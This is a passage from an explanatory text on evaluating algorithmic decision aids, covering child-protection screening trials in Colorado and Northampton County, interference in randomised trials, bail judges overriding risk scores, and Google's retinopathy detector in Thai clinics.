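The teams with the tool did choose different families. Because assignment was random, the children in both groups faced the same dangers on average before anyone intervened. If the children teams chose not to investigate later came to less harm in one group, the teams in that group were probably better at recognising who was safe. These children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool than in the control group (p < 0.1). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared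 with 6% in the control group. The investigators did not normally know the score.

Together, these two estimates imply that investigations prevented more harm than before. If the 70% of children left alone were in less danger by 0.06 standard deviations, the 30% investigated must have been in more danger by 0.14, since the average danger was the same. Yet harm fell by 0.05 across all the children, so the investigated children also ended up better off, by about 0.03. Each investigation would therefore have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than before, which is more than a third of the gap between children whom the county removed and those it did not. An increase that large is possible if visits do much more good for children in real danger, but the estimates are imprecise and the true change may be smaller.

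Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that teams typed during their discussions. The share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody was 4.1 percentage points higher with the tool, compared with 59% without it (p = 0.059). The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", was 4.3 points higher, compared with 65% without the tool (p = 0.039). The researchers suggest that the score summarised the family's past, which freed the teams to think about who was in the household and what had changed.

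The notes are weak evidence for this. The tool's screen listed a separate score for every child in the family, so reading it out would prompt someone to mention the siblings. The list of time words also includes "history" and "past", which describe what the score already summarised. The reduction in harm is better evidence, because it occurred almost entirely in the difficult cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been to hospital. A tool that saves people the work of digging through records should help most in such cases. Even so, the trial can't separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of a screen that reminded people to consider the family's history.

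### Risk and the benefit of investigating

The children at highest risk are not always the ones an investigation would help most. A child's risk, Y(0), is the chance that the child comes to serious harm if the county does not investigate. If Y(1) is the chance of serious harm when the county does investigate, the benefit of investigating is Y(0) − Y(1). A model that predicts risk well may be of little use for estimating this benefit.

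Suppose a county has 100 children like Anna and 100 like Ben, but only enough staff to investigate one group. Anna's family has a long record and already gets help, and a social worker visited last month. Her risk of harm is 30%, and another investigation would lower it to 28%. Ben's family has almost no record, but his mother's new partner has begun hitting him. His risk is 15%, and an investigation would lower it to 5%. If the county ranked the children by risk, it would investigate those like Anna and prevent two cases of harm, instead of the ten it would prevent by investigating those like Ben.

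The Colorado tool predicted removal from home, which is only a proxy for harm, so its link to the benefit was less direct. There were also practical reasons not to follow it. In the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. State law also requires investigating some allegations regardless of the family's history, and forbids investigating allegations that would not amount to abuse or neglect.

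Grimon and Mills think the teams may have been weighing the benefit of a visit as well as the risk, which would explain why investigations did not shift towards high scores. But the trial randomised access to the score, not the investigations, so it can't show how much any group of children gained from a visit. The tests of the teams' choices also measure harm, which is closer to risk than to benefit. Perhaps the teams instead got better at spotting dangers that the score did not capture.

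### What the score would have done alone

The law did not allow the tool to make the decisions, so the trial had no group in which it did. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best that the tool could have done. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. This sorts the children into four groups. Teams investigated about 30% of children at every score, which gives the approximate shares below.

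| Teams' actual decision | Decision by score alone | Approximate share | Outcome used for the score-only estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 9% | The recorded outcome |
| Leave alone | Leave alone | 49% | The recorded outcome |
| Investigate | Leave alone | 21% | The recorded outcome, as if losing the visit did no damage |
| Leave alone | Investigate | 21% | The recorded outcome, minus an assumed benefit R |

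The third row favours the tool because it assumes that investigations helped none of the children whom the score would not have flagged. Nobody knows R, so the researchers tried a range of values.

If every child in the last row could gain the full benefit, average harm would fall by 0.21 × R, and an R of about 0.25 would match the teams that had the tool. But 59% of the control group had no hospital visits, and an investigation can't improve the recorded outcome of those children, so R would have to be much larger. At values of R below one standard deviation, the teams with the tool did better than the score alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. At higher values, they did about equally well.

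The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore stronger than this estimate supports. The result is still evidence against replacing the teams, because they did at least as well as a rule that had been given a generous advantage. But it applies only to this score, and a model trained to predict hospital visits, or the benefit of a visit, might do better.

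The researchers also considered a milder rule that would force teams to investigate the highest scorers, much like the mandatory label in Allegheny. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the tool, the harm index for such children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams that could see the score had apparently found most of the endangered children in this group without being forced to investigate, so a mandatory rule would have added many investigations for little gain.

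The results on race are less reliable. Among children with below-median scores in the control group, teams investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than others in the main regression. With the tool, this gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. When the researchers used the full 1-to-20 score, as they had planned before the trial, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but none of those changes was significant. An earlier version of the paper had reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers traced to a problem with a software command.

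### Northampton County, where staff acted on high scores

Baron and colleagues studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. In the trial, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment afterwards. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

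| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,681 children | 4,752 referrals |
| Who had the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases need scrutiny |
| Change at high scores | No increase in investigations | More placements and services |
| Evidence of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports |
| Later reports | No detectable change | Fell |

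The two results are compatible. Acting on high scores helps if the children at highest risk also gain most from help, and that may depend on what staff can offer. A service or a foster home changes the child's circumstances. The Colorado teams were deciding only whether to send someone to investigate, and another investigation may add little for a family that the county visited last month.

The evidence of benefit is weaker in Northampton because it is based on later reports, which did not reflect the improvement in Colorado. Reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. A child in foster care lives with different adults, and the neighbour who reported the parents may no longer see the child. Services could instead increase reports by bringing more professionals into the home, any of whom might make one. Hospital records for the Northampton children would help show whether they were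 safer.

More placements could also make the tool look more accurate than it is. *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, an article on the local news site LehighValleyNews.com, describes a county tool that predicts whether a child will enter out-of-home care within a year. If supervisors place more children because the children's scores are high, more of the tool's predictions will come true. A later test on the county's stored data would then count placements the tool helped cause as correct predictions.

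The article also describes an early trial run, which may have differed from the arrangement that Baron and colleagues studied. Front-line screeners did not see the score. When a screener decided against investigating, a supervisor ran the case through the tool. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor could drop the case without reading the file. If a fault made many scores too low, as happened in Allegheny, this rule would let supervisors skip the check that caught the errors there.

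### When the same worker handles both kinds of case

Both trials compare cases with a score to cases without one. The comparison is simple only if showing a score in one case does not affect how staff handle the next. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and they call a violation of it interference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that the assumption is likely to fail when the same person decides both kinds of case.

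People like to be consistent, so a supervisor who sees a score for only half of her cases may not build it into her routine, whereas one who sees it every time may come to depend on it. In Raji and Liu's simplest model, the chance that an operator follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected is J = b + a × s, where s is the share of her past cases that came with a score, b is her willingness to follow the tool when she has hardly seen it, and a is how much that willingness grows with exposure.

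Suppose two supervisors have 200 reports each, with b = 0.2 and a = 0.6. In half of the reports, the tool recommends an investigation but the supervisor alone would take no action. In the other half, the tool's recommendation matches what she would do alone. A trial could show each supervisor the scores for half of her reports, or show one supervisor all of her scores and the other none.

| | Scores on half of each supervisor's reports | One supervisor sees every score |
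|---|---|---|
| Reports with a score | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, reports where the tool and supervisor disagree | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of following the tool | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 80% |
| Extra investigations | 50 | 80 |
| Estimated effect | 25 percentage points | 40 percentage points |

Both designs involve scoring the same number of reports, but only the second shows what would happen if the county gave everyone the tool. The first correctly estimates the effect of giving supervisors the tool half the time, but no county is likely to want to use it that way.

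This model changes only the cases that come with a score. Raji and Liu also mention that operators may apply what they learn to the other cases. Suppose the supervisors in the first design notice what tends to produce a high score and start 20 extra investigations among their 200 unscored reports. The control group's rate then rises by 10 points, and the estimated effect drops from 25 points to 15.

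Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If the supervisors can order only a fixed number of investigations, the 50 extra investigations of scored reports leave 50 fewer for unscored ones. The gap between the groups grows to 50 points, even though the county is investigating no more families than before. In another of Raji and Liu's models, operators pay less attention as the tool gives them more high-risk warnings. A trial that shows half of the scores would then overstate the effect of a full launch, when operators would receive twice as many warnings.

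The size of these effects in practice is an open question. Raji and Liu draw on psychological research for their models but did not observe operators changing in this way. They applied the models to simulated judges, using data from a court trial, and found that spreading the scores differently changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. The simulation shows how wrong an estimate could be if judges behave as assumed.

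### How exposed the two trials are

In the Colorado trial, seeing scores for some families could clearly have affected how workers judged the others, because the same pool of about 170 workers discussed families with and without scores, often on the same morning. The trial kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again, but it did not separate the workers.

Grimon and Mills checked whether children were affected by the share of other families discussed the same day who had scores. They found no sign of this, but the margin of error for a typical change in that share was about ±0.04 standard deviations, nearly as large as the main effect. The check also compared only some days with others. Every worker would have seen scores for roughly half of the families over 17 months, and the check would miss any habit formed by that average exposure, because the habit would be the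 same every day. Raji and Liu make a similar objection to tests that shuffle the order of cases, since shuffling leaves the average exposure unchanged.

The researchers also looked for signs that workers learned over time. The effect was similar in each of the first three quarters of the sample and absent in the last. They think this is because children in the last quarter had little time to visit a hospital before the data ended. That is plausible, but the effect would also fade if workers had learned from the tool and begun to treat the control families better.

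Interference, if it matters at all, probably makes the Colorado estimate too low. The number of investigations did not rise in the group with scores, so there is no sign that those families took investigators away from the others. Learning would have helped the control group and shrunk the difference. An effect through attention is harder to rule out, because a team that focused on families with scores might have been less careful with the rest. However, discussions were about equally long in both groups.

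The Northampton trial has the same problem if each supervisor handled some referrals with a score and some without, but the direction of the error is harder to guess. Supervisors acted on high scores, and might have done so more if they had seen a score for every referral. But foster homes and services are limited, and giving places to children with high scores may have left fewer for similar children in the control group. If so, the control children did worse because of the trial, and the benefit of the score would look larger than it was.

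### Randomising workers or offices

The direct remedy is to randomise supervisors instead of cases, so that some have the score for all of their cases and others for none. This prevents the habit of half-using the score, and supervisors can no longer apply what they learn from their scored cases to their unscored ones. Supervisors who share an office still talk and draw on the same budget, so randomising whole offices is safer.

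Randomising whole offices greatly reduces statistical precision. Suppose a state has 20 offices with 240 children each, and outcomes within an office are only slightly correlated, at 0.02. The 4,800 children then provide about as much information as 4,800 ÷ (1 + 239 × 0.02), or roughly 830, independent children. The Colorado trial randomised 4,681 children by household and barely detected its effect. A trial of the same size that randomised offices would almost certainly have missed it.

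An evaluator with enough offices could provide scores for no cases in some offices, half the cases in others and all cases in the rest. Economists have used this two-level design to study job-search programmes, where helping one person may take a job from another. The spillover from scored to unscored cases is the difference in outcomes between unscored cases in the half-use offices and cases in the offices without the tool. Comparing scored cases in the half-use and full-use offices shows whether people follow the tool more or less when they see scores more often.

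Randomising teams is a compromise, and it works only if the teams stay separate. A third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, gave the score to some team meetings and not to others. The transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues analysed came from this trial. According to Grimon and Mills, it assigned teams day by day, so a worker could have the score on Monday but not on Tuesday. A family could also switch groups when someone reported it again.

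For a trial that has already randomised by family, an easier check is to compare the control cases with cases from before the trial. If workers now choose different kinds of families even when they see no score, they may be carrying over what they learned from the tool. The comparison is less reliable if other conditions also changed, and the Colorado trial began during the pandemic, when reports were at about 80% of their usual number.

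## Judges who override bail recommendations

In the two child-protection trials, researchers chose by lottery which families would have a score. Many courts already assign cases to judges almost at random, and researchers have used this to study whether bail judges who override an algorithm have information that the algorithm lacks.

After an arrest, a bail judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money as security, or order detention. Algorithms inform the decision by predicting whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released.

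Bail is the standard example of selective labels because a defendant in jail can't skip a hearing, so nobody learns whether he would have. A judge may find out within weeks that she released the wrong person, but she never finds out that she jailed the wrong one, so nobody can directly test her reasons for jailing people.

Liu and colleagues point out that a judge who requires a secured bond sets the amount, but the defendant is released only after paying it. Two defendants with the same risk and the same bail can therefore have different results, with one released and the other detained because only one had the money. Which outcomes are missing from the data then depends on defendants' finances as well as on what the judge thought of them.

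### Letting the model jail more people

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for comparing a model with human judges when outcomes are missing for the defendants the judges jailed. Because of this gap, an evaluator can simulate a model jailing people whom a judge released, but not releasing people whom the judge jailed. Contraction therefore starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose records have the fewest missing outcomes, and has the model choose which of them to jail.

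Suppose Judge Adams and Judge Brown each decide 1,000 cases, and a release counts as a failure if the defendant misses court or commits a new crime.

1. Find the most lenient judge. Adams released 900 of her defendants, and 126 of them failed.
2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. Brown released 700 of hers, and 84 of them failed.
3. Work out how many more people the model must jail. Matching Brown's release rate means jailing 300 of Adams's 1,000 defendants. Adams jailed 100 herself, which leaves 200 for the model.
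4. Rank Adams's 900 released defendants by the model's score and remove the 200 with the highest scores. Suppose 56 of those 200 had failed.
5. Count the failures among the 700 who remain. There are 126 − 56 = 70.

| Who chose the 700 releases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Brown | 84 | 12% |
| The model, from Adams's releases | 70 | 10% |
| Random removal, from Adams's releases | 98 | 14% |

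Brown did better than chance but worse than the model. Adams released all 700 people on the model's list, so nobody had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The method therefore still works when judges act on information missing from the file.

This method can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, so these records can't show how the model would do at a release rate of 95%. It also relies heavily on one judge's caseload. With 700 releases on each side, the gap of two percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, and the court would need nearly three times as many cases to rule out chance.

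The model's result also depends on Adams's own decisions. The 100 people she jailed stay in jail throughout, so if she chose them well, the model gets some of the credit. Suppose the model alone would have released 40 of them and jailed the next 40 people on its list instead, 8 of whom failed. The model alone would then have had anywhere from 62 failures, if none of Adams's 40 would have failed, to 102, if all of them would have, compared with Brown's 84. The comparison is most reliable when the lenient judge jails few people and the model would also jail most of them.

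### When judges see different defendants

Contraction assumes that both judges see the same mix of defendants, which is true on average if the court assigns cases at random. Suppose instead that Brown works nights, when the police bring in more people with long records. With Adams's caseload, she might have had only 63 failures among her 700 releases, fewer than the model's 70. The comparison would still show 84 failures for Brown and 70 for the model, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model was better.

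An evaluator can check whether the two judges' defendants are alike in age, charges and prior arrests, but not whether they are alike in traits that nobody recorded. For example, if the court sends cases with frightened witnesses to its most experienced judge, the two caseloads could look the same on file but differ in risk.

Some institutions have no second decision-maker to compare with the first. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) uses the same one-sided approach on Prosper, an online lending site where many investors jointly decided whether to fund each loan and at what interest rate. The study treats the interest rates on funded loans as the investors' ranking of risk and compares it with a model's ranking. Given one loan that defaulted and one that did not, the model ranked the defaulting loan as riskier about 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the investors.

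This is a fair test of who would have picked better from the funded loans, but it understates what the investors knew. Their score doesn't count their earlier decisions to turn down the applicants who worried them most.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The journal article and the 2023 working paper report the same main result. The detailed figures below come from the working paper, which covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

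The city's algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest, which is about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. The rate differs between courts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines a judge who overrode slightly more than 30% of recommendations, usually with a more lenient decision.

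A judge may override an algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient in general, or because she disagrees about which defendants are dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

ΔM = (misconduct rate among the people she released) − (misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share)

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. A strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does has a ΔM of zero, however many recommendations she overrides. If ΔM is positive, a judge's disagreements with the ranking made her decisions less accurate.

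The second term is hard to estimate because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and their outcomes are missing. Contraction avoids this problem by relying on one lenient judge. The researchers instead used all 62 judges. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. From this line, they estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if the city released everyone.

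They then repeated the exercise using only defendants below a given risk score. The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of all defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate for that group was 13.8%. A judge who releases the same share and has a misconduct rate of 16% therefore has a ΔM of about 2.2 points.

Like contraction, this method depends on defendants being assigned to judges by chance. Judges in the city rotate through shifts, and defendants arrested at similar times had similar recorded characteristics regardless of which judge they got. Without using this assignment, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

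### Most overrides made decisions worse

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, give or take one point. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

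Both estimates are imprecise. For the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm, the margin of error runs from about 78% to nearly 100%. For the 69% who did worse than random, it runs from about 41% to 97%, so it is only a best guess that most judges did worse than random. The 90% does not depend much on extending the lines all the way to full release. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

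The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13 of every 100 defendants who came before the court. Detaining the same number at random would have reduced that to about 12. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants to 14.7%, as the researchers note, but it would have raised the total to almost 15 per 100. Detention prevented some misconduct, but the judges seem to have chosen whom to detain no better than chance.

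Bad luck is unlikely to explain why these judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The algorithm wasn't unusually good either, since the city's tool just adds up points. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

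### Useful information and noise

In this city, the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so no one could have told the two groups apart without studying the outcomes. Override frequency was more informative in a 2018 study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which Angelova and colleagues cite. Managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse staff.

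The researchers use "private information" for anything a judge knows that the algorithm doesn't, whether or not it is useful. Such information, V, is useful if it changes the odds of misconduct (Y = 1) among people with the same inputs X, so that P(Y = 1 | X, V) differs from P(Y = 1 | X). A defendant's untreated addiction might do this. V is noise if it affects the judge's decision but not the odds, as in the researchers' example of whether the local football team won that week. A judge can also err by giving useful information too much or too little weight.

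To find out which kind of information the judges were using, the researchers sorted them into two groups. They called a judge low-skill if she had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise, so even a judge with an 85% chance of being worse would count as high-skill. As a whole, the high-skill group still had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

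The researchers then trained a model for each group of judges to predict its decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, so each model captured only how its group usually responded to those inputs. The two models' decisions had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The difference between the groups therefore came from the decisions that the models failed to predict, not from one group reading criminal records better than the other. In those decisions, the high-skill judges improved on their usual habits and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

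The room for such departures varies between courts. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found that small formulas could capture most bail decisions in misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, though some judges treated similar defendants very differently. Decisions that predictable probably depend little on information outside the records, as with those of the Allegheny hotline workers.

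In the mid-Atlantic city, researchers could see much of the private information. Judges there usually decide from a written report before the hearing. The hearing takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes, so a defendant's demeanour has little chance to affect the decision. Besides the algorithm's inputs, the report lists details such as race, homelessness, whether the defendant has a telephone and any special dangers a court officer noted.

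Low-skill judges used some of these details badly. They were less likely than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although these facts weakly predicted misconduct at most. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted special dangers, even though those notes did predict misconduct.

But such habits explain only a small part of the gap. The researchers' imitation of the low-skill judges accounted for about 1 of the 3.5 points once they added the report's extra details, and that estimate is imprecise. The rest came from decisions that did not follow any pattern in the coded information. Those decisions may have been noise, or the judges may have acted on details that the researchers had not coded. The high-skill judges' advantage is equally hard to trace to particular facts in the report.

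### An unrelated crime

The clearest evidence of noise comes from what judges did after handling the case of a defendant whom police had arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while he was free awaiting trial. Such a case gives the judge almost no information about the next defendant. Usually a different judge had released the person, so the case doesn't even show that the judge's own past decisions were too lenient.

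Over the next four shifts, release rates nevertheless fell by 5.4 percentage points. They fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill ones. The drop was 10 points for defendants who were not white and less than one point for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm had rated low-risk. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had not learned anything lasting.

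### What the better judges did differently

Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not predict which judges were skilled. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The researchers tested several characteristics, so this one difference could easily be due to chance.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, and less to demographics such as race. The answers fit the court records, but they come from few people, and judges may not know or admit what influences them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls the evidence on private information suggestive and notes that even the full sample of 62 judges is small.

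At the same risk score, low-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to require money bail. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. To set money bail well, a judge needs to know what the defendant can afford, and the report doesn't include that information. If the judge guesses wrong, a harmless defendant may stay in jail for lack of money, or a dangerous one may pay and go free.

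The difference in conditions also makes it harder to say what the high-skill judges were good at. Treatment or supervision may prevent misconduct, so a judge who orders it for the right people would have a low misconduct rate even if she were no better than the algorithm at predicting who would commit misconduct without it. Both contraction and the 62-judge comparison assume that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him. The researchers cite evidence that money bail doesn't change how released defendants behave, but that evidence doesn't cover treatment or supervision. Some of what they measure as skill at prediction may be skill at choosing whom treatment or supervision would help. The same difference between risk and benefit complicated the Colorado trial.

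### Judges with other aims

A judge could reply that she was never trying to minimise misconduct. She may have released a riskier defendant because he had small children at home, or jailed a safer one to protect a particular victim. On this view, a high misconduct rate reflects different values rather than poor predictions.

The reply is weaker for bail than for many other decisions, because the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so. Sentencing judges, by contrast, may pursue several aims at once. According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when these judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. Some of those departures could be deliberate mercy, and a comparison based on reoffending alone would count them as mistakes.

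Bail judges may still have aims the law doesn't permit, and Angelova and colleagues tested several. To allow for judges who cared mainly about serious crime, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges didn't appear to be sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, because the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, as measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. To check whether judges were favouring a particular group, the researchers also looked within groups defined by race, age, education and severity of charge. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

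These checks can detect only aims that involve recorded information. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. Out of mercy, she frees ten people who care for small children and each have a 30% risk of misconduct. To keep her release rate the same, she jails ten others who each have a 10% risk. On average, this adds two cases of misconduct among the 80 releases, raising the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points, about the size of the average gap in the study. If the files don't mention the children, her results look exactly like those of a judge who can't tell who is dangerous. Mercy on that scale would have to be common to explain the findings, but the researchers could not detect it directly.

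A judge may also want to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that recommendations change what a judge risks by making certain decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm had recommended leniency.

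Fear of blame could also explain why judges became stricter after an unrelated violent crime. They may have estimated each defendant's risk as before but become less willing to release risky defendants. If so, misconduct among the defendants they released should have fallen, because they would have kept the riskier ones in jail. The estimated fall was only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about five points, which is too imprecise to confirm or rule out this explanation.

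Outcome data can therefore show that a judge did worse at the task the law sets, but not fully why. A court could learn more by asking judges to record their reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose defendants released for the sake of their children failed more often than others with the same score. The judge was making a trade-off if she had expected this, but was mistaken about the risk if she had recorded them as safe.

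## An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

Court records show what bail judges decided but not how they worked, so researchers had to infer the reasons for overrides from patterns in the outcomes. A more direct method is to watch people use a system and ask them about it. Google did this in Thailand with a detector of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness without early treatment. The detector had done very well on stored photographs, but in the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses gave it.

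### From stored images to the clinic

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an MIT Technology Review article. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of these patients every year. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. Google's system was meant to give a result in under 10 minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic.

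*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system flagged 97% of the images with disease serious enough for a referral (its sensitivity), while human graders flagged 74%. It correctly cleared about 96% of the images without such disease (its specificity).

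The photographs came from the programme that would later use the system, so the test avoided the common mistake of using unrepresentative patients. But all 25,326 images were gradable (clear enough for a reader to judge), so the test measured how well the system read clear photographs, not how often a busy clinic would produce them. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) notes that many eye-screening studies have the same gap.

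In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe what happened when nurses began using the system. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics, over eight months according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. They started before the system arrived and continued during a prospective study of its accuracy, which followed new patients instead of using old records. Most of the researchers worked for Google and so had an interest in the result, though much of what they reported was unflattering.

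### Why the system rejected so many photographs

Google had designed the system to reject any image below a certain quality instead of guessing. This protects accuracy, but it makes the system depend on how nurses take the photographs.

Room lighting was one problem. Pupils shrink in a bright room, so less light gets into the eye and the photograph comes out dark. The stored image doesn't include a record of the lighting, so an analyst can't tell whether a dark photograph came from a bright room or a patient with a cataract. The offline test had also left out images that were too dark to grade. Lighting was an unmeasured variable, but a clinic could easily record it with a light meter or a note of which room the nurse used.

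The nurse's handling of the camera also matters. An image file usually doesn't record how the nurse positioned the patient or how many attempts came before. Camera software could log the operator and every attempt, but skill would still have to be estimated, for example from the share of first attempts that succeed. The medical news site MDedge reports on a Temple University study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The two settings had different patients, which may explain some of the gap. But some of the primary-care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall, a problem with how the photograph was taken rather than with the patient's retina.

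The Thai nurses were also photographing dozens of patients an hour. A collection of images doesn't show how many patients were waiting, though appointment times would reveal most of that. It is harder to record what a hurried nurse skips, such as retaking a blurred photograph. The system added to the pressure because nurses spent time retaking or editing images it had rejected. Data from before the launch could not have included this work, since the system caused it.

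### Slow uploads and long journeys

The system ran on remote servers, so nurses had to upload each photograph. Engadget reports that this took 60 to 90 seconds per image and that the connection sometimes failed. An offline test doesn't include this delay because the images are already on the computer. A server can log how long each upload takes, but it may have no record of an upload that never started because the clinic had no connection.

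One nurse blamed slow internet for a morning when she and her colleagues screened only 10 patients in two hours, or one every 12 minutes. At the speeds Engadget reports, uploading one photograph of each eye takes two or three minutes. Outages, retakes or something else must have taken up the rest of the 12 minutes, so the nurse's explanation may have been incomplete.

When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. A clinic could record the distance to the specialist and ask about lost wages, but it could hardly measure how much a lost day matters to a particular family. Even a complete file of a clinic's images would omit anyone who avoided screening because they might have to travel to the specialist.

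Whether referred patients make the journey to a specialist can matter more than the detector's accuracy, as a simple formula shows. Let r be the share of patients with the disease whose images the system rejects, s its sensitivity on the remaining images, and a the share of referred patients who go. If the clinic refers everyone whose image the system flags or rejects, the share of patients with the disease who reach a specialist is a × (r + (1 − r) × s).

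Suppose the system rejects 21% of images, and those patients are referred to a specialist along with the ones it flags. Its sensitivity on the remaining images is 97%, but only half of the referred patients make the journey. Then about 49 of every 100 patients with the disease reach a specialist. A perfect detector would raise that to 50, while persuading 60% of referred patients to go would raise it to about 59.

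### What the nurses knew

The nurses were most frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and the patient's referral journey was unnecessary. Their opinion of the image did not spare the patient the referral, whereas call workers in Allegheny County could investigate a family despite a low score. Google's team later considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

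Whether that would be safe depends on how often nurses are right about the images the system rejects, which the fieldwork did not measure. Beede and colleagues found that nurses' ability to assess photographs varied. Most felt comfortable spotting the disease but did not know how to grade its severity. Their judgement had already affected how quickly some patients got help. Under the old arrangement, nurses emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and some sent worrying ones by instant message to get a faster answer.

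Evaluators could have asked nurses to record their opinion of each rejected image, then compared those opinions with the specialist's later findings. The comparison would cover only the patients who travelled to the specialist, unless the evaluators arranged examinations for the others.

In the interviews, some nurses also said they wanted to learn from the system's readings. Others hoped the readings would help them convince doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. A nurse who wants this support might trust a reading too readily when it matches her own, though Beede and colleagues did not test this.

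### What observation can and can't establish

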